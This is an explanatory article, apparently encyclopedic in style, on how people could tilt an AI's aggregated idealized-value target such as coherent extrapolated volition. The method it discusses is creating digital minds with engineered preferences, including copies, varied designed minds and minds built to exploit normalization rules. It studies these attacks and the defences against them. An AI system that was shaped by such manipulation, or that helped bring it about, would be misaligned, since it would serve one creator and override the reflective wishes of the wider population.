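# Creating minds with engineered values to shift an aggregated idealized-value target

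## Idealized-value targets, the extrapolation base and digital minds

An idealized-value target is a goal for an artificial intelligence (AI) that depends on what some population would want after ideal reflection, rather than what its members ask for today. Writers on AI ethics have proposed such targets mainly for hypothetical systems powerful enough to shape everyone's future. The builders would specify how to find out what people would want if they were better informed and more reflective, and the AI would act on the answer. This way, the builders would not have to write their own moral opinions into the AI. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

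An aggregated idealized-value target depends on who belongs to the population, which can change. Suppose an AI will decide whether to dam a river according to what the 10,000 people of the valley would want on reflection. Of these, 6,000 would want the river left alone and 4,000 would want the dam. One resident who favours the dam then creates 3,000 digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may have experiences or interests of their own, and gives each a lasting wish for the dam. If the AI counts every mind equally and follows the majority, the dam now wins by 7,000 to 6,000, without the resident persuading anyone or tampering with the AI. The 3,000 newcomers are designed minds, their wish for the dam is an engineered preference (one that someone chose for them), and the change they cause in the combined result is the tilt.

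*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) counts as manipulation any action that alters a society's aggregate values to the actor's advantage. This includes killing people who disagree as well as creating minds that agree. Creating minds could be the easier of the two, since copying software onto new hardware might be enough. The danger is a future one, because AI systems that follow a society's combined values were still uncommon in 2024 and were used mainly for research.

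### How coherent extrapolated volition works

CEV starts from the ordinary problem of helping someone who asks for the wrong thing. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky argues that giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him, because he wanted the diamond and only guessed that it was in A. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B. Extrapolation gets from the decision to the volition by working out what a mind would want if it knew more, thought longer and understood itself better.

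With two boxes, the step is trivial. For harder questions, the AI would need a detailed model of Fred's mind. It would apply changes to the model, such as new knowledge, a year of thought or fifty years of growing up, while leaving the real Fred unchanged, and estimate what the changed Fred would want. The definition of CEV lists these changes in a series of clauses.

- "Knew more" corrects mistakes of fact, as with the boxes.
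- "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see, and prefer, a much simpler way.
- "Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that a person would disown. Fred means to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. A look inside his mind shows that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow hatred altogether. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so his volition does not include it.
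- "Had grown up farther together" adds the influence people have on one another, so that the AI does not model each person as if alone in a padded cell.
- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people's own standards govern the process. Before working out what follows from a desire, the AI works out whether Fred would want that desire to count.

Yudkowsky also names three ways an extrapolation can be less than solid. *Spread* is unpredictability. For example, there may be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, with nothing about you determining whether you will. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you had it but would complain if you did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. You would agree with a short-distance wish as soon as you heard it explained. A medium-distance wish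 would seem obvious only after long education and argument, and a long-distance wish would be incomprehensible to you. Wanting box B is short-distance, and sparing Steve is medium-distance. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess.

These measures come from thinking about humans, whose desires are often uncertain and conflicting. A designer who chooses a mind's preferences could in principle make them firm, consistent and easy to state, so the mind would show little spread or muddle.

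The word "coherent" refers to the last stage, where the AI acts on wishes that agree across the population, allowing for how strong and settled they are. Yudkowsky presented CEV as an "initial dynamic" rather than a permanent government, meaning a first procedure whose main job is to find out what procedure people would want in its place. That replacement might be an improved method of extrapolation, a constitution, or something that is not an AI at all. The programmers would therefore only need to start from something good enough to correct itself, even if they got some details wrong.

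Yudkowsky acknowledged that self-correction has a drawback, though, because a majority of extrapolated wishes could rewrite the procedure to exclude the minority. A faction that tilted the first round might therefore gain more than one favourable decision, since the first round can also determine who takes part in the second.

### Three choices that designers cannot avoid

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of any such target into standing, measurement and aggregation.

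Standing is the question of who is included. In CEV, the minds with standing form the extrapolation base, and the AI extrapolates and combines their wishes. Measurement is the question of how the AI finds out what each of them values. An environmentalist who drives fast will seem to value speed if the AI watches her driving, and fuel economy if the AI asks how she thinks she should drive. CEV measures values by extrapolation, but designers must still decide how long the imagined reflection lasts and whether it happens alone or in company. An artificial mind's values might also be legible in its source code.

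Aggregation is the rule for combining minds' extrapolated wishes, and it fixes each mind's weight, or how much its wishes count. Even with three voters, majority voting can leave no option that beats every other. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A and the last C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Baum argues that designers cannot leave these matters for the AI to figure out. They cannot ask a society who should belong to it without first deciding whom to ask. In many countries, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. This qualifies Yudkowsky's hope for a procedure that repairs itself. A later round can admit new members or change the rules, but the members of the first round decide whether it does.

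In the valley, the resident's plan depended on three choices by the AI. It gave the new minds standing, took their wish for the dam at face value and counted each mind equally. A different choice at any of these points might have reduced or removed the shift in the target.

### Existing humans or all sentient beings

Yudkowsky proposed starting from humanity "as they exist today" and letting the extrapolated majority decide later whether to extend citizenship to, for example, chimpanzees. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, defends that starting point more fully. It also warns that CEV is far too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI.

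One reason to start with only humans in the extrapolation base is that designers could be wrong about who matters. If they include all mammals from the outset, they may lock in a judgment that people would have revised on reflection. If they include only humans, and humans on reflection would want mammals included, the extrapolation will include them anyway. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange, and a person can care about the welfare of squirrels without wanting to live under whatever a vastly enhanced squirrel would choose.

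Neither consideration is enough to support a base of all humans. The discussion on Arbital concedes that the AI's builders could use the same reasoning to include only themselves, trusting their own extrapolated wishes to look after everyone else. A political argument is supposed to stop them. "Everyone now alive" is a Schelling point, a line people can settle on without bargaining because it stands out. It includes everyone who could feel cheated and fight over the AI, along with infants and uncontacted tribes, whom it would seem callous to leave out. It excludes the dead and inhabitants of other planets because they are not here to object.

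A commenter on the same page denied that the line stands out. Someone with many children might argue for giving weight to future generations, a rich person for weight in proportion to present influence, and a traditionalist for giving weight to all humans who have ever lived. The commenter added that equal weight for everyone alive takes influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. I do not think the political argument can stay the same once digital minds exist, either.

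Digital minds that were already running when the AI started could object to being excluded, and so could humans who had become attached to them.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret argues for a wider base that extrapolates the wishes of all sentient beings, present and future. If CEV consulted only men, or only the head of the company that built the AI, those people might, on ideal reflection, care about everybody else as much as themselves. Few of the excluded would accept that gamble, and Moret argues that a humans-only base subjects animals and digital minds to a worse one, because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves. Factory farming is evidence of how far this neglect can go. The stakes could also be enormous, because an AI that served only human wishes might run vast numbers of simulations or internal subprograms that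 suffer.

Moret responds to the worry about error by arguing that uncertainty about whether a being matters is a reason to include it rather than exclude it, since excluding it risks harming it and some risk of harm is worse than none. Moret therefore concludes that the extrapolation base should include any entity with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, and that future minds should be added once they exist. Moret considers these reasons strong but accepts that they could be outweighed.

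The argument is persuasive about moral status, meaning mattering morally for one's own sake, but less so about weight in the target. Humans could forbid the torture of digital minds without giving those minds a say in what happens to the river. Moret would reply that protection at someone else's discretion is fragile, and the example of the men-only base supports that reply. But the cases differ, because nobody created women to win a vote. The low threshold for entry also makes manipulation easier, because a builder would need to create only minds that *might* be sentient.

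The threat that someone will create minds to shift the target arises only with an open base, one that admits minds created after the rule is known. With a closed base, new minds affect the result only to the extent that existing members care about them. The cutoff date for membership matters as much as which kinds of beings qualify. A base of "everyone alive when the AI starts" is open if people learn of the rule beforehand, although human births are a slow way to exploit it. A base that begins closed can open later if its members' extrapolated wishes favour admitting new minds.

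### How many digital minds there could be

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI and policy specialists, philosophers and forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to fare well or badly. The definition covers brain simulations as well as AI systems.

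The median respondent put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the probability that someone will ever create one at 73%. The median probability that one would exist by the end of 2025 was 4.5%, rising to 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

The number of digital minds could then rise fast. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long it would then take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. (Welfare capacity is the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a morally significant way.) The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Respondents pointed out that whoever can afford to train one such system will probably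 have the computing power to run many copies, that copying is cheap, and that digital minds might themselves be motivated to replicate. A minority expected much slower growth, which raised the mean for a billion humans to 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

The sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important, as Caviola and Saad warn. Other surveys provide some check on this. A survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, cited in *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), found median probabilities of 25–30% for AI with subjective experience by 2034, not far from the smaller group's figures. In a 2026 survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about consciousness in infants, only 6% of respondents selected current AI systems as a group with some conscious members, and 39% selected future ones. *We Built a Mirror and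 Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) notes that this question had no agnostic option.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to learn and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. One set of estimates adds up likely uses, such as virtual friends, robot pets and simulated employees. The other projects the supply of AI chips and assumes that digital minds receive a small share of it, 0.01% in the moderate case and 0.1% in the optimistic case. The optimistic case also assumes that computing power grows faster.

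| Year | Uses, median | Uses, 97.5th percentile | Chips, moderate | Chips, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 14 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |

The highest estimate of the number of digital minds in a given year is about 80 to 470 times the lowest, depending on the year, so no single figure deserves much trust. Shiller finds that the main limit is unlikely to be computing power and is instead demand, because companies will build digital minds only where customers want them. Someone who builds minds to add weight to a target doesn't need customers. If people expected the extrapolation base to be open to newly created minds, forecasts based on ordinary uses could therefore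 be too low.

Neither forecast settles what counts as one mind. Caviola and Saad looked for a suitable criterion but found none. Shiller counts the roles that users encounter, so one model on one cluster of chips might count as a hundred virtual friends. An AI that gave each mind equal weight would have to know whether to count that model as one mind or a hundred.

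## The difference between copying a mind and designing one

Someone could exploit this doubt about counting by copying a single mind many times. Wei Dai's short story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010) describes such an attempt, and readers proposed various defences. Most of these work better against copies than against minds that differ from one another but share one wish.

### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

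The story takes place in 2045, when Dr. Evil is losing a race to build the first machine intelligence. His rival is the Singularity Institute, whose researchers devised CEV. The institute's AI is in final testing and will start extrapolating humanity's wishes in a week. Dr. Evil can scan a brain and run it as software, but too slowly to catch up.

Dr. Evil then realises that he may not have to. CEV is supposed to give all humans equal weight, and an upload (a software copy of a person's brain) surely counts as human. If he uploads himself and makes a trillion copies, the rest of humanity will have less than 1% of the weight. He has room for only a few hundred uploads, but a trillion identical files compress to little more than the size of one, so he decides to keep the copies in a compressed archive. The AI might count identical copies as one person, so he gives each copy a unique experience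 before adding it to the archive. The whole trillion still fits because the copies have almost everything in common, and he only has to wait for the week to pass.

The unique experiences are meant to defeat a rule that merges exact duplicates. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) similarly point out that existing voting rules that neutralise exact copies offer no guarantee once someone adds slight noise to a copy.

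Any defence has to be in place before the AI combines the wishes. Scott Alexander suggested in the replies that the AI would commit to destroying the copies of anyone who tried this, since the threat would deter people and leave everyone better off. Wei Dai asked by whose values that would be better, given that Dr. Evil's copies would have 99% of the weight. Alexander conceded that the AI would stop later imitators but would not undo the original scheme.

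### Defences against copies

An obvious defence is to merge minds that are nearly the same. One reader proposed weighting each mind by how far it diverges from the minds the AI has already scanned. Dr. Evil's copies would then together count for slightly more than one person.

But ordinary people also resemble one another. The commenter Tiiba compared the proposal to an election with one vote per party, in which believers in Time Cube, an eccentric internet theory, would have almost as much influence as the Democrats. Another commenter, PhilGoetz, objected that insane people would get a lot of weight and members of a homogeneous culture very little. JoshuaZ asked whether identical twins who grew up together should count for less than two strangers.

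Later mathematical work shows how an AI could merge near-copies without a sharp line between copies and everyone else. In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) developed a method for news feeds that attackers flood with variations on one message. The method uses a measure of distance between posts. Two posts are neighbours if the distance between them is within a given threshold, and posts with the same neighbourhood form a class. In the simplest version, each class gets an equal share of the weight and its members split that share equally. With five classes, for example, each member of a class of three gets one-fifteenth. The final weights are an average over all thresholds up to a limit, α. Near-copies belong to the same class at most thresholds, so they mostly split a single share.

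Suppose a feed has *n* posts and an attacker adds variants within a distance ρ of one of them. If every threshold counts equally in the average, the campaign's share of the total weight cannot exceed

*W* + 2*n*²ρ/α,

where *W* is the weight that posts within α of the original, including the original itself, had before the attack. The number of variants does not appear in the formula, so the attacker cannot get past this limit by adding more of them.

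For a population of billions, the *n*² makes the guarantee worthless unless the copies are almost perfect. The method did better in tests than the formula guarantees. In simulated feeds of 30 posts, the campaign's share levelled off as the number of variants grew. In a feed of 26 posts, 20 variants took up almost half the feed under equal weighting, but only about as much as a few independent posts under the new method. Six similar posts by independent users also lost weight because the method cannot distinguish genuine agreement from a coordinated campaign, which is a milder form of Tiiba's objection.

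Other replies proposed counting something besides minds. A commenter called Blueberry considered counting unique experience. If a person has lived 300,000 hours (about 34 years) and a copy differs by one hour, the copy would count as 1/300,000 of a person. Blueberry rejected the idea, arguing that ten trillion such copies would overwhelm the Earth's population, but at that rate they would count as only about 33 million people. Matching eight billion people would take 2.4 quadrillion copies, so the rule is a better defence against Dr. Evil than Blueberry thought. It would not stop someone who could give each new mind a full life of its own. If the AI judged experience by memories, a creator might also write the memories in.

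Another reader suggested weighting minds by the computing time they will use in future. Archived copies that never run would then have no weight, while people who could afford more computing power would keep some advantage. But future computing time depends on what the AI decides to run, and the AI is supposed to use the weights to make that decision.

One proposal was to have the AI extrapolate all the humans who *could* exist, instead of only those who do, so that copying a person would not change the result. Wei Dai answered that the AI would then need a definition that picks out human minds from all possible minds. The designers might choose a prototype human and include every mind within a certain distance of it, but the result would depend entirely on the prototype. If they could choose any prototype, they could get whatever result they wanted and might as well have the AI extrapolate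 their own wishes. If they used the average of all existing humans, Dr. Evil's copies would shift that average.

A follow-up suggestion was to find the boundary around existing humans and include every possible mind inside it. Copies would add nothing because they would fall inside the existing boundary, but a designed mind with unusual traits could still push it outwards. MugaSofer objected that every possible mind has a counterpart with exactly opposite wishes. The two would cancel out unless the definition of "human" excludes some wishes, in which case whoever writes the definition decides which wishes count.

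According to two replies, Dr. Evil's plan might fail even without a special defence. The first reply was that extrapolation might reform the copies, who on reflection might even want to reverse the scheme. This depends on how far ideal reflection can change a mind's basic wishes. The second was that each copy wants to rule the world himself, so the trillion copies would be rivals. JoshuaZ pointed out that this rivalry disappears if Dr. Evil wants *a* Dr. Evil to rule the world, or wants to destroy the world. A designer can avoid the problem by choosing a wish that does not refer to the mind that has it, as with the 3,000 digital minds in the valley, which all want the same dam.

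### Different minds with one wish in common

An early reply to Wei Dai warned that when hardware for running emulated minds is cheap, minds with unrepresentative values could quickly become the majority, even if none of them are copies.

Let *B* be the existing members of the extrapolation base, *D* the minds that someone adds, and *F* the procedure by which the AI turns a population's wishes into a target. The general threat is a tilt in the target, which is the difference between *F*(*B* + *D*) and *F*(*B*). Dr. Evil produces a tilt by making the members of *D* alike in almost every way. A designer needs them to share only one preference, chosen to move the target in the direction the designer wants. Their memories, temperaments, cultures and most of their opinions can vary as much as those of humans do. The designer must also make sure that nothing else the minds want outweighs the shared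 preference.

Suppose an AI in the valley compares these five invented minds, all of which want the dam.

| Mind | Latest memory | Temperament | Culture | View on taxes | Main interest | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Market day | Cautious | Valley farming | Lower | Church music | Dam |
| Copy of resident | A rainstorm | Cautious | Valley farming | Lower | Church music | Dam |
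| Human neighbour | A wedding | Bold | Valley farming | Higher | Football | Dam |
| Designed mind A | A sea voyage | Playful | Island fishing | Unchanged | Astronomy | Dam |
| Designed mind B | An exam | Solemn | City trading | Abolish | Cookery | Dam |

If the AI merges minds that match on at least five of the six traits, it will merge the resident with the copy, who differ only in their latest memory. The two designed minds share only one trait with each other and with everyone else, so each counts in full. Lowering the bar to two traits makes matters worse, because the resident and the copy would then also merge with the human neighbour, who comes from the same culture, while the designed minds would still count separately. Lowering it to one trait would merge the designed minds, along with everyone else in the valley who wants the dam.

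A more refined measure of distance has the same weakness. Berriaud and colleagues note that an attacker can escape their limit only by producing genuinely dissimilar messages, which is what a designer of varied minds would do. Their method also lets the user choose the distance measure. If the AI weights views about the river most heavily, it will catch the designed minds by treating everyone who agrees about the river as nearly the same person.

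One of Blueberry's replies is a rule that applies directly to the shared wish. The first mind with a given goal would count in full, the next for a tenth, the next for a hundredth and so on, so all the minds with that goal together could never count for more than 10/9 of one mind. This would stop the designed minds in the valley from swaying the wish by their numbers. But since the AI cannot tell them from other supporters by comparing traits, it would have to apply the rule to everyone. The 6,000 residents who want the river left alone would also count for at most 10/9 of a person, so the two sides would be nearly equal regardless of how many minds each had or how those minds came to exist.

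### Four kinds of created mind, and an accident

A copy inherits all its original's preferences, including any that are of no use to the copy's maker. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, leave it open whether an exact or nearly exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability for AI agents, gives a reason to treat some copies as separate, since an agent with coherent goals may include more than a model's learned parameters, such as its memory and context. Counting copies as one person therefore seems most reasonable when nobody has run them, as with those in Dr. Evil's archive. Copies that have lived apart for years have a better claim to count separately, but they may also have stopped wanting what their maker wants.

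Varied minds that share an engineered preference are the hardest case for a similarity test, and someone might build them for benign reasons. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that once digital minds outnumber humans, one way to protect humans might be to create a supermajority of contented digital minds motivated to uphold the arrangement. This would use the same technique as the dam-builder's. Shulman and Bostrom treat the ethics of engineering preferences so precisely as an open question.

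Minds designed only to oppose a plan don't need to agree on anything else, including what should happen instead. One could oppose a dam for the sake of the fish, another because the river is sacred, and a third because it wants a bridge there. Such minds could prevent agreement on an outcome even if they couldn't impose another. CEV may be especially vulnerable to this. In a passage that one of Wei Dai's readers quoted, Yudkowsky wrote that it should be easier "to counter coherence than to create coherence", and that the AI should listen carefully for "no". He meant this to protect people from an overconfident AI, but it also means that a creator might need fewer minds to stop a plan than to get one adopted.

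The remaining kind is a mind made very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist and one that wants someone to press a particular red button at least once. The wish for fourteen stars is already satisfied, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer one plan for the river to another. The wish about the button could be more useful to the creator, who could wire the button to the machinery that starts building the dam.

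Minds like these could also shift the target if the AI tries to satisfy as many wishes as it can with limited resources, because satisfying a million of them might use fewer resources than satisfying one human. Some philosophers would disregard odd preferences, such as a wish to count every blade of grass on Princeton's lawns. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers could give minds recognisably human wishes for love, knowledge and achievement, and use few resources to satisfy them in virtual reality.

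The target can also be shifted by accident. One of Wei Dai's readers imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV, splits into a trillion branches to test a trillion hypotheses, and happens to be still working on the problem when the AI starts counting. A more likely case is a company whose digital minds are used everywhere and share a leaning that nobody chose for its effect on a target. Shiller notes that digital minds are still largely hypothetical, but language models already produce something similar when they invent people.

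Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, used six language models to generate roughly a million personas, descriptions of fictional people for use in simulated surveys. They began with 1,000 people per US state, using census data on age, sex, race and state, and had the models add more and more detail, from income and occupation to political views, hobbies and life stories. A model then predicted how each persona would vote. The predictions for the 2024 presidential election were closest to the real result when the personas contained only the census data. As the models added detail, the simulated voters moved to the left, until in one experiment every state voted for the Democratic candidate. The personas also came to prefer environmentally friendly cars, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

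These personas are only text, but their invented details seem to have caused much of the shift. The model that predicts their votes may have its own bias, but it gave more accurate predictions from the census data. The pattern also held when one model wrote the personas and another predicted their votes. *The Personality Trap* (2026) used five language models to generate people from answers to a personality questionnaire, and those people were disproportionately young, educated, white, Western and politically progressive.

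A company that built digital minds in this way could give them different jobs, hobbies and life stories and still end up with a population whose values were skewed in one direction. If the company then discovered the skew, realised that it favoured its own interests and decided to leave it alone, it would be hard to say whether the skew was still an accident.

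## How much influence designed minds gain under different rules for combining values

Whether someone skews a population on purpose or by accident, the effect on the result depends on the rule the AI uses to combine wishes. To illustrate how much the rules differ, suppose the extrapolation base contains 8 billion humans and *K* designed minds, and the AI is considering a plan to settle Mars that all the designed minds oppose. Assume for now that the AI counts each of them as one mind, that their opposition survives extrapolation, and that no rival responds by creating minds on the other side.

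### Averages, majorities and thresholds

The AI could rate each mind's support for the plan from −1 (total opposition) to +1 (total support), and go ahead if the average is above zero. If the human average is +0.2 and every designed mind is at −1, the average for the whole population is

(8 × 0.2 − *K*) / (8 + *K*),

with *K* in billions. The average falls to zero when there are 1.6 billion designed minds, and any more make it negative. At that point they are only a sixth of the population.

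The creator needs fewer minds when humans are indifferent or evenly divided. If the human average were +0.01, 80 million designed minds would cancel it, but at +0.9 it would take 7.2 billion. The creator also needs more minds if their engineered preference is weaker. It would take 16 billion minds at −0.1 to cancel a human average of +0.2. A population too small to reverse the decision could still have some effect if the AI puts more resources into plans with more support. For example, 800 million designed minds at −1 would lower the average from 0.20 to 0.09.

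Under majority voting, with humans split 60 to 40 in favour, it again takes 1.6 billion designed minds to offset the difference between 4.8 billion supporters and 3.2 billion opponents. The number is the same because a majority vote is an average in which every supporter counts as +1 and every opponent as −1. The creator now gains nothing by making the minds care deeply, because a lukewarm opponent has the same vote as a passionate one. Creating fewer than 1.6 billion minds also does not change the result.

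Under a third possible rule, the AI acts only when a large share of the population agrees. Suppose that 95% of humans support the plan and the AI requires 90% agreement. About 440 million designed minds would bring support below 90% and block the plan. To impose the opposite, such as a permanent ban on settling Mars, the creator would need 90% of the population to favour the ban. Even if the 5% of humans who oppose the plan all support a ban, the creator would need 68 billion designed minds.

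In general, if a fraction *a* of *H* humans support a plan and the AI requires support from a fraction *t* of all minds, blocking the plan takes more than *H*(*a*/*t* − 1) designed minds, and imposing the opposite takes *H*(*a* + *t* − 1)/(1 − *t*). The next table keeps human support at 95% and varies the threshold.

| Agreement required | Designed minds needed to block the plan | Designed minds needed to impose a ban |
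|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.2 billion | 7.2 billion |
| Two-thirds | 3.4 billion | 14.8 billion |
| 80% | 1.5 billion | 30 billion |
| 90% | 0.44 billion | 68 billion |

A high threshold makes it harder for a creator to impose anything on humans, but easier to block what nearly all humans want. If the 561 million digital minds in Shiller's median estimate for 2040 all shared an objection, they could block the plan at the 90% threshold even if nobody had built them to do so.

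### Coherence and blocking

The amount of agreement CEV requires depends on what the AI would do with it, rather than being a fixed percentage. The AI needs less consensus to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer everyone into one, in keeping with Yudkowsky's rule that coherence should be easier to counter than to create. He describes coherence as a quantity that rises as more people actively agree, as they feel more strongly and as their philosophy becomes more settled. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less.

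Distance, muddle and spread all weaken an instruction to do something faster than they weaken an instruction not to do something. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not understand. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

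These rules favour a creator who is happy with things as they are. A wish that nobody settle Mars is simple to explain and rules out one kind of future. Human support for settling Mars may rest on hopes about the distant future that are hard to extrapolate, in which case the AI would discount it more heavily. The creator might therefore need fewer than the 0.44 billion objectors in the table.

A creator who wants one particular future might try to bring it about by designing a different group of minds to veto each alternative. Each veto would be narrow, but together they would leave only the creator's choice. To prevent this, the AI would have to judge the vetoes by their combined effect and require the same high level of agreement that it requires for steering toward a particular future.

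Within two days of writing these rules, Yudkowsky doubted whether they belonged in the initial procedure, and he left his doubts in the published text. He worried that if every change required broad agreement, people might never get far from the programmers' first attempt. He would accept compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making rules, because a requirement to compromise is almost impossible to remove when removing it also takes compromise. He thought a sufficiently strong win might need to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. He now regarded the rules about coherence as optional, and thought they could be part of the initial procedure only if they didn't obstruct its revision.

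Designed minds create a problem under either version. If blocking is easy and applies to the procedure itself, the 0.44 billion objectors could stop humans from closing the base to new minds or reducing the objectors' weight, even if 95% of humans wanted to. If a strong win is enough to rewrite the procedure, a creator with 68 billion minds could do much more than ban the settlement of Mars. The first version seems safer against a takeover, but a creator could exploit it sooner and with far fewer minds.

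### How strongly a mind wants something

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to consider how strong preferences are. In his example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%. To balance, each strong preference would have to count about six times as much as each weak one. Suppose that all the humans in the Mars example have weak preferences, with 95% in favour. At six to one, 1.2 billion minds designed to have strong, unmuddled opposing preferences would cancel the human majority. If every preference counted equally, it would take 7.2 billion.

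An AI has good reason to give weight to how strongly people hold their values, because doing so can protect minorities. Arbital argues, for example, that animal-rights activists should not have to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence can meet their needs in other ways, so even a small group that strongly opposes it should be able to prevent it. An AI that ignored strength to defend itself against designed minorities would also leave these groups unprotected.

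But the AI first needs a way to compare the strength of one mind's wishes with another's. Shulman and Bostrom explain why von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory of utility does not provide one. The theory describes a person's preferences with numbers that fit the choices the person would make between gambles. Suppose Ana's numbers are 0 for staying on Earth, 1 for a trip to the Moon and 2 for a trip to Mars. She is then indifferent between a certain trip to the Moon and a coin toss between Earth and Mars. The numbers 0, 1,000 and 2,000 would describe the same choices. Either set shows how much Ana wants Mars compared with the Moon, but not whether she wants Mars more than Ben does.

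A designer therefore cannot strengthen a mind's wish, in this sense, just by multiplying all its utilities by a million, and the AI needs something beyond the utilities to put different minds on a common scale.

One approach, known as normalization, tries to give every mind an equal say by rescaling its utilities. In the simplest version, each mind's best option gets 1 and its worst gets 0. No mind can then gain influence by claiming, or even having, desires of superhuman intensity. Shulman and Bostrom identify three things that equal-say methods leave out:

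- They ignore how complex a mind is, so a digital thermostat might have as much say as a person.
- They ignore emotion and the other signs that people use to judge how much they and others want something.
- They give a powerful agent with good alternatives the same weight as an agent with neither power nor alternatives, so the powerful agent may have no reason to cooperate.

If the AI counted the values of something as simple as a thermostat, it would favor a creator who can make minds with fewer resources by making them simpler. The AI could require some level of complexity or emotion, but a designer who knew the requirement could build minds that only just meet it.

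Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a contract between the parties, weighted by their real or hypothetical bargaining power, might deal with the third problem. Designed minds would then have no more influence than their bargaining power justified, however strong their wishes were. But this comes close to "might makes right" and offers no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their power. It would also do little to restrain a creator who already controls a great deal of hardware, since hardware is a source of bargaining power.

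A rule that gives every mind equal influence overall can still give designed minds more influence over a single question, such as whether to settle Mars. A human's scale might run from a world of torture to a flourishing world, with the settlement of Mars accounting for only a thousandth of it. If a designed mind cared only about Mars, it would count for as much as a thousand humans on that question. With humans split 60 to 40, 1.6 million designed minds would then be enough to cancel the majority, instead of the 1.6 billion needed if each counted for one human.

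### A single mind that outvotes everyone

Another way to give minds an equal say is to rescale each mind's utilities to the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread across the options. The AI then adds up the rescaled utilities and chooses the option with the highest total. Thomas Cederborg describes a serious flaw in this method in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025).

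Cederborg imagines Bob, who wants exactly one outcome and regards all others as equally bad. Most people would be nearly as happy with many slight variations on their favourite outcome. A simplified calculation shows why Bob has the advantage when the AI scales each person's utilities to a variance of 1. Suppose there are *N* possible outcomes, and Bob gives 1 to his favourite and 0 to the rest. His variance is about 1/*N*, so the AI must multiply his utilities by about √*N*. An ordinary person who gives 1 to half the outcomes and 0 to the other half has a variance of 1/4, so the AI multiplies that person's utilities by only 2.

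With 10,000 possible outcomes, Bob's wish therefore counts about as much as those of 50 people who oppose him. With more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ outcomes, he outvotes all 8 billion humans. That is not many outcomes for a powerful AI. Cederborg, for example, considers a choice between successor AIs that differ only in how many votes each person's representative gets, from 0 to 10²⁰. Varying just two people's votes would give about 10⁴⁰ options. The flaw also affects two related normalization methods.

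Cederborg recognises that Bob is an unlikely human, but a mind like his would be simple for a designer to specify. The creator would need only one such mind, with no need for the varied memories and personalities that help designed minds pass a similarity test. The simpler rule that sets each mind's best option at 1 and worst at 0 would stop Bob, because he could score his favourite at most one point above any other option. The rule for combining wishes can therefore matter more to the creator than the number of minds.

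In the replies to *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, one commenter doubted that anyone would use targets like these for the first human-level AI, because an AI that follows instructions would be easier to build and its builders would rather have it serve their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg answered that the people who control such an AI might later use it to build one that serves the whole population. A long gap between the two AIs would not remove the risk from designed minds, and could give creators time to study the expected rule and build minds to suit it.

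### Bargaining with minds that want to do harm

The AI could simulate a negotiation instead of adding up utilities. The best-known proposal began as advice for one person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory delegates in proportion to how plausible the person finds it. The delegates bargain and then vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

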